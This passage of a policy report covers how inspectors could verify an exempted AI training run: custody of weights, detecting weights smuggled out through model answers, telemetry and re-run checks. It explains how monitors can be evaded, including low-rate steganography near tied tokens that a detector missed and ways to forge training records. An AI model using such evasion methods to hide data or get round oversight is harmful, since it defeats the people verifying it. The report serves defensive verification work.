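| Security level | The level of protection, and who assessed it |
| Permitted uses | For instance, reading scans for hospitals, with no publication of the weights |
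| Transfers | Sender, recipient, date, route and approval |
| Derived models | Every model made from this one, each with its own entry |

Derived models need their own entries because a hash identifies a file, not a model. If the developer compresses the weights from 16 bits each to 8, the file shrinks from 100 gigabytes to 50 and its hash changes, although the model behaves almost as before. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, also changes the hash. A hospital could fine-tune the medical model on up to 33 billion tokens without reaching the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

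Distillation is harder to trace because the student doesn't have to contain any of the teacher's weights. A customer who can only send questions to the medical model could collect the answers and train a student with a billion weights on a trillion tokens. That would take 6e21 FLOP, which is also below the reporting threshold. The developer can't declare a student it doesn't know about, but it can forbid distillation in its contracts, require customers to report fine-tuned versions, and watch for accounts that request answers on that scale.

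### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access logs |
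| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying difficult, more than one person to authorise sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, logs protected in hardware |
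| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority | Facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

An exemption can't just require "SL3", because RAND offers the levels as guidance and not as a compliance standard. Somebody would have to turn them into requirements that an inspector can check. The medical developer should probably meet at least SL3, since SL2 doesn't protect against theft by the developer's own employees. Whether it needs SL4 depends on how capable the final evaluation shows the model to be. A state would gain little from stealing a medical model that was no more capable than DeepSeek-V3, which took about as much compute to train and which anyone can already download.

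In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker said that companies don't publicly claim to meet particular security levels. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess from more than a year ago. Anthropic's new restricted clusters may have raised its level since then, but a list of improvements doesn't show which attackers a system can stop.

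If the medical developer lets hospitals run the model on their own machines, each hospital becomes another holder of the weights, and few hospitals could keep out a criminal syndicate. It would be safer to keep the weights in one place and let hospitals send their scans there, although some will have legal reasons not to send them.

### Other copies

An inspector can hash the file on the developer's server and confirm that it is the declared one, but this does not establish that the weights came from the declared run. A hash also cannot prove that no other copy exists. Searching for files with the same hash would find only unaltered copies.

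The chip register won't reveal a hidden copy either, because the medical model fits in the memory of two H100s, too few to need registering. Inspectors therefore have to rely on measures that make copying harder or leave evidence of it.

If the weights are encrypted in storage, a stolen copy is useless without the key. But the machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption protects backups much better than it protects a working server. The key also has to be protected, and because it is only a few dozen bytes long, it is easy to copy.

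Limits on outgoing data work best for large models. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice. If hardware let at most 10 gigabytes a day leave the building, a thief would need 100 days to remove a one-terabyte model but only 10 to remove the medical model. The limit should therefore depend on the model's size. It would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

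Access logs show who opened the weights, provided nobody can edit the logs or bypass the system that keeps them. Employees may know things the logs don't show, and the whistleblower protections in Scher and colleagues' draft expressly cover people who report false declarations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but point out that their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Copying the weights may take only one person, unlike a secret training run, which needs many, so there may be no accomplice to report it.

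Witnessed deletion would cover copies that the developer no longer needs, and would work like the certified destruction of chips in MIRI's draft. An inspector would check that the file's hash matches the declaration, watch the developer overwrite or shred the drive, and sign a certificate. Ordinary deletion isn't enough, because it often leaves the data on the drive until new data overwrites it. The certificate proves that one copy is gone. If the same checkpoint later turns up elsewhere, the certificate is also good evidence that the custody declaration was incomplete.

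### Detecting weights in a model's answers

A model that serves customers has to send text out of the building, and an attacker who controls the server could hide the weights in that text. At many points in an answer, several different words would fit, so the attacker can encode data in which word is used while the text still looks normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the model's answers on a trusted machine. The software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the trusted machine should pick the same tokens. A mismatch may indicate a hidden message, but rounding differences between chips also cause some mismatches.

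For one open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues report that their method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. With the same traffic, stealing the medical model would take about 20 days. The paper gives a false-positive rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its introduction. If these rates are per token, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms a day at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower.

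A patient thief can keep mismatches rare enough to pass for rounding errors. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up weak evidence over many answers. Their detector starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of how often an honest server produces one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. An honest server's score doesn't tend to rise. The detector averages seven such scores, each for a different severity of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the prompts and equipment stay the same, the chance that an honest server triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

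Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models with 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each attack. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the detector caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms. The rule from Rinberg and colleagues missed all these attacks and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had set it to sound an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, which makes the comparison a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified when to sound one.

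An attacker who knows the seed can limit the hidden data to places where two tokens are almost tied, which is slower but looks more like rounding error. The detector caught this attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token but missed it on another at 0.030, even after 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, the medical model's weights would take about 27 trillion tokens to leak, or more than 70 years at a billion tokens a day. A 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so a thief who already had an encrypted backup could get its key in a few dozen answers. Keys for backups should therefore never be on a server that answers customers.

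These results are encouraging, but the method addresses only one of the ways the weights could leave the building. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that a very slow theft may not matter, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That is less true under a moratorium, which is supposed to stop better models from replacing it.

### Sale, insolvency and the end of the duty

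The custody duty should last until an inspector has certified the deletion of every declared copy of the weights, or until the international body decides that the model no longer needs protection. Until then, the developer could renew its declaration every 90 days, as states do for the chip register in MIRI's draft, and report any transfer beforehand. Publishing the weights would make custody pointless, so it should need separate permission.

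A sale of the weights can follow the draft's rules for moving chips, under which the sending and receiving states both take part in an international transfer. A sale of the company is easier to miss, because control of the weights changes without any file moving. The exemption should treat a change of control as a transfer and require the buyer to accept the custody duties before the sale goes through.

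Insolvency is worse because the people who guarded the weights may have left, the bills for secure storage may go unpaid, and the liquidator has a duty to get the best price for the company's assets. The highest bidder for the medical model might want to turn it into something else. No draft agreement covers this. The exemption could require the developer to name a replacement custodian before training and set aside enough money for a year of storage and a witnessed deletion. The state would also need a law that binds liquidators to those terms.

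Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time, the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and other assets that could help create superintelligence. The draft doesn't mention model weights among these assets, but a custody rule should cover them when a state withdraws.

### Whether the international body should hold a copy

If the international body had its own copy of the weights, it could retest the model at any time. Scher and colleagues point out that new ways of prompting could make an old model much more capable, so one evaluation at the end of training may not be enough. A copy would also preserve evidence if the developer deleted its own.

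Giving the body a copy of the weights would create a second target for thieves. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in any year (an invented figure). Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% with one holder and 33% with two, if the risks are independent. The body would also hold models from many developers, so a single break-in could expose all of them.

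Article XIII of MIRI's draft denies governments access to models they didn't train, which is hard to reconcile with the body's duty to share its information with the United States and China. If weights count as information, a developer that gives the final model to the body is also giving it to both governments. The governments could then learn something about how the developer trained the model, since access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

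It would be better for the body to keep only the hash and test the weights where they are already stored, which Article XIII allows if the cluster is monitored. The developer would keep a sealed, encrypted copy for later tests, and opening it would require one key from the developer and another from the body. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that rival states secure jointly. These would suit both the copy and the tests, but they list these clusters as still to be built.

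## Checking declared compute against hardware records

The medical developer's compute budget, progress reports and final total all come from its own count. Inspectors can compare that count with hardware telemetry (measurements of chip activity, such as power draw and memory use). Collecting these measurements doesn't require reading the training data.

An inspector may want to know whether a chip is training a model, how much computation it has done, or whether it is working on the declared run. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. For example, a chip could be training at the declared speed, but on computer code instead of the declared radiology reports. The table shows what inspectors can learn from each kind of record. The "operator" is whoever runs the machines, in this case the developer.

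| Record | Is the chip training? | How much has it computed? | Is it doing the declared run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Usually clear | Roughly, if they cover the circuits that do the arithmetic | Unclear |
| Power and current meters | Usually clear | A loose upper limit | Only whether the work resembles an earlier recording |
| Network traffic | Often clear for large runs | Unclear | Which machines are working together |
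| Job logs | What the operator wrote | Chip-hours | What the operator wrote |

### Telling training from other work

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether outsiders can recognise training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA's GPUs, which include the H100. The counters track power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, among other things, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip. The experiment included 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Some runs were training and others were inference, physics simulations, video processing or cryptocurrency mining.

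Using 30-second windows of readings from some of the runs, software learned which patterns went with AI training. It correctly classified 98.2% of the windows from runs it hadn't learned from.

Training can be distinguished from inference partly because it uses roughly three times as much energy per token. But a simple rule based on the type of arithmetic isn't enough to tell them apart. When Rahman and Tajdari compared arithmetic with memory traffic in 286 inference-type workloads on an H100, 35% fell within the range for training. The software also has to track how the readings change over time.

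The software's false-positive rate was 3.06%, so if it checked 10,000 windows of 30 seconds each from chips that weren't training, it would wrongly flag about 306. If there were also 100 windows of real training, it would catch about 99 of them, but about three quarters of all its flags would be false.

This becomes a serious problem in a large building. Suppose a bank rents the other 2,048 chips in the medical developer's facility only for inference. Those chips produce 5.9 million windows a day, and the same error rate would give about 180,000 false flags. Inspectors could ignore any flag that doesn't last several minutes. This would probably help less than it would if errors were independent, because a workload that looks like training in one window is likely to look like training half a minute later.

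In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the optimiser updated the weights, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, which changes the current it draws.

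In both experiments, accuracy falls when the operator disguises training. The built-in counters also need protection from tampering, because the operator controls the software that reads them.

An outside probe avoids the tampering problem if inspectors own and guard it, but the medical cluster would need 2,048 probes. Neither experiment came close to that scale, and Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs at once.

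A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, and the cluster's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it checked every five minutes, a building running only declared inference would set off about three false alarms a day, which an inspector could look into.

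Those results come from simulated data, and other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger the alarm. Still, they begin to show how often power-based detection raises false alarms. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had measured this, and argued that regulators need those figures before they rely on the method.

All three methods identify the kind of workload but don't measure its total FLOP, so a run of 1e22 FLOP and one of 3e24 FLOP would both be classified as "training". Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures fluctuations in current but not the average, so nobody could calculate the chip's energy use from it.

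That result is nearly useless for the medical run itself, because the developer has already declared the training. The methods are more useful for chips that shouldn't be training. Inspectors could use them to check that the bank's half of the building isn't contributing to the run, and that the medical cluster stops training when an evaluation halts the run.

### Why utilisation has to be checked

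Inspectors can work out how much the chips have computed from chip-hours and utilisation. They can check the chip-hours against job logs and the chip register. A false utilisation figure can hide an entire illegal run.

Suppose the medical developer declares 25% utilisation instead of 40%. At 25%, its 2,048 chips need about 69 days to do 3e24 FLOP, so it asks for 3.4 million chip-hours. If it really achieves 40%, those chip-hours yield:

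3e24 × 40 ÷ 25 = 4.8e24 FLOP

The undeclared 1.8e24 FLOP exceeds what the moratorium allows without an exemption. The developer could finish the declared run in 43 days and spend the other 26 on a different model. An inspector who counted only chips and days would find nothing wrong, and the totals from the model and hardware formulas would match.

A declared utilisation of 25% would be plausible, since even an expert at running these chips can do worse. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), reports that training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks on a group of the company's own large clusters, although 35–50% counts as healthy. Inspectors therefore need to measure utilisation instead of judging whether the declared figure is plausible.

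Pedersen and colleagues propose a way to do this with counters that NVIDIA's chips already have. Nearly all the arithmetic in training happens in circuits called tensor cores, which multiply grids of numbers. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active, and another gives the clock speed:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with active tensor cores × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

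If the tensor cores are active in 45% of cycles and the clock runs at 89% of its maximum, utilisation is about 40%. In controlled tests, where the researchers knew exactly how much arithmetic the chip had to do, estimates made this way were within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. Across 608 real training jobs, the estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the training software's figures. That agreement is good but far from exact, partly because of errors in the software's figures.

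In one case, the training software for a job on 288 GPUs reported 54.27% utilisation when the counters showed 25.58%, because its formula didn't fit the model's unusual design. A declared figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without anyone having lied.

Chips often pad their calculations with zeros to fill fixed-size blocks, which adds 2–3% on average to the counters' totals for large, well-shaped calculations. The counters also include work that the model formula leaves out, such as recalculating discarded results. The percentage is relative to the chip's peak speed in the number format in use, so inspectors still have to confirm the format. These errors are correctable or small compared with the gap between 25% and 40%.

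Inspectors must also ask for the right counter. "GPU utilisation", one of Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, measures the share of time the chip is busy with any task. A chip can be busy all the time and still do arithmetic at only a quarter of its peak rate.

If the chips run at 40% utilization instead of the declared 25%, the undeclared compute grows by about 2.6e22 FLOP a day and would take 38 days to reach 1e24 FLOP. Inspectors who read the counters in the first week can ask for an explanation long before then.

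### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors would need to know the chips' energy efficiency to calculate the FLOP total from electricity use. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, but inspectors would have to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring each chip's use precisely could require redesigning the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply.

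The efficiency of the chips is also uncertain. The energy cost of an operation depends on the voltage, the number format and even the numbers the chip is multiplying. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation this uncertainty leaves room for. In simplified form:

hidden FLOP the meter can't rule out = uncertainty in the expected energy use ÷ lowest energy cost of one operation

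They measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s, an older chip, and compared the result with the machine's maximum capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity could have gone undetected. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips are faster in some formats than in others.) The strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under observation, reduced the figure to 0.059.

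The medical cluster could do at most 7.5e24 FLOP in 43 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to it, a power meter alone could miss up to 8.7e24 FLOP, which is more than the cluster could do, so the meter would not provide a useful limit. The strictest checks would reduce the possible hidden compute to 4.4e23 FLOP, which is below the 1e24 ceiling but still more than four times MIRI's limit for post-training.

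The worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at once. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. A meter alone can't confirm that the work ran. Power readings are therefore much better for catching a false claim that chips were idle than for checking a FLOP total.

### Matching the records to the declared run

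Job logs list which job ran on which chips and when. They are the only hardware record that includes the declared run's name, but the operator can enter any name. A cloud company's records would be better evidence, but the medical developer owns its chips, so no cloud company has records to compare with the developer's.

Sharing chips makes the records harder to interpret. Erben and colleagues note that when several programs use a GPU at the same time, nobody can currently measure each program's utilisation separately. The exemption should therefore require the developer to reserve its 2,048 chips for the declared run and do its other work on other chips.

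Inspectors can tell from network traffic which machines are working together. A full set of corrections to the medical model's weights is as large as the model itself, about 100 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text. If heavy traffic flowed between the developer's machines and the bank's, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether the run was using more chips than declared.

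They could also make such traffic impossible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The bank could run its models in 16 such groups, but the groups couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit and monitor the site.

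The closest experiment to a test of declared work is in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 GPU while it did permitted work, which meant running a small language model or sitting idle. His software then checked for departures from that recording, so it didn't need examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

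The method depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for almost all of the chip's declared idle time. That error would be obvious, but if the recording includes forbidden work, the monitor can later miss that work without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip does during the recording.

False alarms would again be a problem at scale. One every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 5,600 a day across 2,048 chips, although this rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The experiment also doesn't show that the method could verify the medical run, because its declared work didn't include training. If the developer swapped clinical notes for computer code and changed nothing else, the chips would do the same kinds of calculation in the same order, and the current would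 probably look much the same.

Records from the whole building can narrow the search for hidden runs. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre verifies as many of its workloads as it can and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this with verified receipts for each workload, which would add up to the data centre's total capacity without revealing what the workloads contained:

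unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

The medical developer's building has 4,096 chips, which provide about 4.23 million chip-hours in 43 days. The medical run accounts for 2.11 million. If the bank can verify another 2 million, about 114,000 remain unaccounted for. That is enough for 1.6e23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is too little for a second medical run but enough for substantial post-training. The bank would have to explain the gap, perhaps with maintenance records.

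### Hardware that signs its own records

Inspectors could rely on chip counters much more if the operator couldn't alter them. The usual proposal is attestation, in which secure hardware digitally signs each reading. The inspectors send the chip a random number. A protected processor takes the reading, attaches the random number, and signs both with a secret key stored inside it. The inspectors check the signature using a matching public key. Because they send a new number each time, the operator can't answer with an old reading.

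Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for their method. The operator must be unable to interfere with the path between the counters and the monitoring software, the readings sent to inspectors must be signed, and the chip must confirm at start-up that the monitoring software is the approved version. Without the start-up check, an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference. The method also depends on keeping the signing key secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign false readings.

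A signature would prove that a reading came from a particular chip and that nobody had changed it. Inspectors would still have to interpret the reading, and even a genuine record of nine counters doesn't contain a FLOP total. The hardware would also need to sign tensor-core activity, clock speed and number format.

Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A protective casing would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Unlike power readings, this design could provide evidence about the declared run itself. But the processor would have access to the model and the data, so the developer would need to trust it as much as the inspectors did.

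These tools are not ready, so a moratorium that started tomorrow would have to work without them. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their paper on covert compute that neither tamper-resistant paths for reading the counters nor monitoring software with attestation existed yet.

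NVIDIA sells GPUs with a feature called Confidential Computing, which can restrict a chip to approved code while keeping the code and data private. However, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The feature may be adequate to protect one cloud customer's data from another, but under a moratorium the operator has the chips in its own building and might have its government's help.

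### What installed chips can support now

The developer could start recording tensor-core activity, clock speed, power draw and memory use on its 2,048 H100s without new hardware. Reading Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters once a second on every chip would produce about 68 billion numbers over 43 days. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages, because logs from every chip become unwieldy in large clusters. A sensible arrangement for an exempted run would be for the developer to send hourly averages to the international body and keep the full records on site, where inspectors could ask for any hour.

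Inspectors should install their own power meters on the racks and compare the readings with the chips' counters. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a small scale by plugging a desktop computer into a smart plug. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall was about 0.97 times the GPU's reading, plus a fairly steady 76 watts for the rest of the computer. An operator that faked its counter readings would therefore have to make them consistent with a meter it didn't control. Estimates were typically off by 38 watts even on this one machine, so inspectors would need to calibrate the comparison for the medical developer's racks.

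If the chip-hours, tensor-core activity and rack power all agree, a large hidden run becomes much less likely, provided nobody has forged the counters, though these records can't prove that the medical run used exactly 3e24 FLOP. When they disagree, inspectors know which machines and days to ask about. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often make up for technology that isn't ready. A developer whose chips can't sign their own records should therefore expect more visits.

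## Checking code, data and weights by re-running and inspection

Inspectors can use hardware records to estimate how much the medical developer's chips have computed, but the records are little help in determining whether the model was trained on clinical notes or computer code. To find out, inspectors can repeat parts of the training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's. They can also visit the facility and talk to its staff.

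### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues split verification into two goals, ensuring that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A declared use can break the rules even if the declaration is true, for instance if the developer lists virus genomes that its exemption forbids. Undeclared uses may happen on the 2,048 declared chips or on chips in a building that isn't on the register.

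Strong checks in one place don't make up for weak checks in another, because a developer can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 20% of the time (both figures are invented), a cheating developer with its government's help would build the data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of this by itself.

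| Layer | How it works | Use for the medical run |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips sign records of the code and data they ran | Could cover the whole run, but today's chips probably aren't secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between machines | Could reveal extra machines, but nobody can yet confirm a whole workload this way |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters measure the chips' activity, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | The most direct test of which data the developer used |
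| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Undeclared chips, data or copies of the weights |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Contradictions in the developer's account |
| National intelligence | States use satellites, informants and intercepted messages | Secret sites |

The three technical layers still need a lot of research, so the three that depend on people could start sooner. The analysis by Baker and colleagues covers projects using thousands of chips for several months, and the medical run is at the bottom of that range or just below it. Methods based on samples and approximate measurements can miss small violations. An exempted run that started soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors in the building and employees willing to talk. Re-running would be added once there was a machine both sides trusted.

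### Repeating parts of the run

Baker and colleagues credit Jia and colleagues (2021) with "proof of learning", the idea of checking a training run by repeating random parts of it. In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips securely log snapshots of the weights, which a later re-run would have to match. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on proving which data a model was trained on, and tested defences against several ways of faking the proof.

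Before training the medical model, the developer might divide its 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 segments of 10 billion, each of which would take the cluster about an hour to process. It would also file hashes of the code and of the data, in the order the model will read it. After each training segment, it would save a checkpoint and file a hash of that too.

Inspectors then pick a segment at random. The developer loads the code, the segment's data and the checkpoints from before and after it onto a trusted machine, which checks them against the filed hashes. The machine then trains from the earlier checkpoint on the segment's data and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. If the developer declared clinical notes but trained on computer code, the weights will differ because the two kinds of data produce different updates.

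Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run:

chance of picking a false segment = 1 − (1 − share of segments that are false)^(number checked)

If 5% of a training run's 1,000 segments are false and inspectors check 60, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that every segment is equally likely to be picked, that a false segment always fails the check, and that the developer can't predict which segments will be picked. Inspectors must therefore pick the segments only after the developer has filed the hashes. Otherwise the developer could train honestly on the 60 chosen segments and train however it liked on the other 940.

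Five per cent is also a lot of training, equal to 500 billion tokens, or as much as all the computer code in the developer's declared data. If only 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, and inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance. If only one segment is false, 60 checks would miss it 94% of the time.

Re-running the 60 segments would take 1.8e23 FLOP, or 6% of the run's compute. A trusted cluster of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 16 hours for each segment and 41 days for all of them. Inspectors could check segments while training continued, and stop the run if one failed. Making the segments a tenth as long would cut the compute for checking to 0.6% of the run's, since the chance of detection depends on how many segments are checked, not on their length. But the developer would then have to store and guard 10,000 checkpoints instead of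 1,000, and their weights alone would fill a petabyte.

### Why honest results differ

Two training runs with the same code and data can end with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may combine their results in a different order each time, and different models of chip may use different orders. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so these small differences carry over.

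Inspectors therefore need a tolerance. They could repeat one honest segment several times, measure how much the results vary, and fail only segments that fall well outside that range. According to Baker and colleagues, experiments by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest that random variation in the hardware is small compared with the signs of cheating. However, researchers have tested these methods only to a limited extent. A developer could also add a little undeclared text to each of the 1,000 segments, so that each differed only slightly from an honest one, and a loose tolerance might let them all pass.

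A tight tolerance produces false alarms. If each honestly reported segment has a 1% chance of failing its check, an honest developer has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. Before accusing anyone, inspectors should re-run a failed segment, ideally on the same type of chip the developer used.

Reinforcement learning adds deliberate randomness, because the model picks among likely words when it writes its attempts. The developer can record the random seeds and the groups in which the chips processed the prompts, so the trusted machine can reproduce the attempts. Baker and colleagues think it is feasible to exactly repeat this kind of text generation.

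### Forged records that pass

A re-run can confirm that the declared inputs lead to the declared result. Inspectors also need to know that the developer couldn't have produced the record in some other way. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and colleagues, call the first requirement "faithfulness" and the second, which is much harder to establish, "uniqueness".

A developer could join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so 60 random checks would probably miss it. Inspectors can instead check every checkpoint for an abrupt jump in the weights, which takes little compute. They can also test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the text it was supposedly just trained on, because models predict recent training data better than older data.

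A developer might also be able to work backwards from a model it has already trained, choosing starting weights or a data order that would produce it. To prevent this, inspectors could supply a random number after the developer has filed its data, and the software would use that number to set the starting weights and shuffle the text. The medical developer would have to give up some control over the order, which matters if it wants to save its best clinical notes for the end. The defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training material during the run and nobody can shuffle it in advance.

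The training code itself could be dishonest. A program might ignore the clinical notes and copy in finished weights hidden in the data files. It would pass every re-run, because it would copy in the same weights each time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring code with a fixed structure:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

The gradients are the corrections that the software calculates from the model's errors, and u is the optimiser. Inspectors could limit u to a short program, of perhaps 10,000 characters, and calculate the gradients with their own software. Anyone trying to insert hidden weights would then have to do it through the gradient calculation, which is much harder. Inspectors would still have to examine the code that makes the predictions.

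A re-run also doesn't reveal how many times the developer did the work. Suppose the developer claims it had to repeat eight days of training because the run became unstable. If it trained for those eight days only once, it has 5.6e23 FLOP to use for something else. Inspectors would have to look for near-identical work in the records and ask why there was so much of it.

Baker and colleagues list further tests, but don't know which combination would rule out every forgery. A developer would find it difficult to defeat all of them at once, and the engineers who helped could report it. These obstacles may well be enough against a company acting alone, but a state with its own research programme would have more time to find a forgery method nobody had thought of.

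Even a perfect re-run confirms only which files the developer used, not that they are medical, so inspectors still have to sample and read them. Some data may be disguised, such as genetic sequences written to look like ordinary text. Inspectors can compare token frequencies with those expected in clinical notes, or have another AI model look for anything odd. They can also ask the developer to trace randomly chosen passages to a public dataset or a named hospital, although a supplier might be part of the deception.

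### A machine that both sides trust

The trusted machine has to handle the developer's code, data and weights without leaking them, and its results have to convince a rival government. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and operate the computers while the developer's side controls the room and everything that leaves it. If the only output is a pass or fail for each segment, 60 checks reveal at most 60 bits, compared with about 800 billion bits in the medical model's weights.

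Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted computing "a tall order". One difficulty is the choice of chip. The medical developer uses American-designed H100s, which Chinese inspectors may suspect of containing a hidden feature that falsifies the check. If they use Chinese chips instead, somebody has to convert the code, and the rounding differences will grow. Imitating an H100 in software on other hardware would avoid both problems, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. It might be practical for a few individual calculations, but not for a whole segment.

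### Inspectors in the building

Under Article VII of MIRI's draft, states accept continuous checks on chip use at every declared cluster. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the international body chooses among methods that include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared work. If it decides that the available methods can't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

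At the medical facility, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the chip register and follow the network cables to see whether any lead to the bank's machines. They could watch an engineer calculate the hash of the code on the cluster and compare it with the filed hash. They could also check the building against its plans, since a locked storeroom might contain another row of servers.

Seals would reduce how often inspectors had to repeat this work. Article VII doesn't list them, though Scher and colleagues point to the more than 23,000 seals that the IAEA uses at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could seal the spare chips and the unused network ports between the two halves of the building. Someone could still break a seal, but that would leave evidence for inspectors to find on their next visit.

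The draft's ban on taking data or storage devices out of the training facility is sensible but worded too broadly. Read literally, it would stop an inspector from leaving with a hash or a power reading. The exemption should list what inspectors may take, such as hashes, serial numbers, meter readings and test results.

Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. That may be unavoidable for a military data centre, but it would be a poor arrangement for an exempted run. It is reasonable to require a developer that wants permission to train above the ceiling to do so at a site inspectors may enter.

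### Challenge inspections

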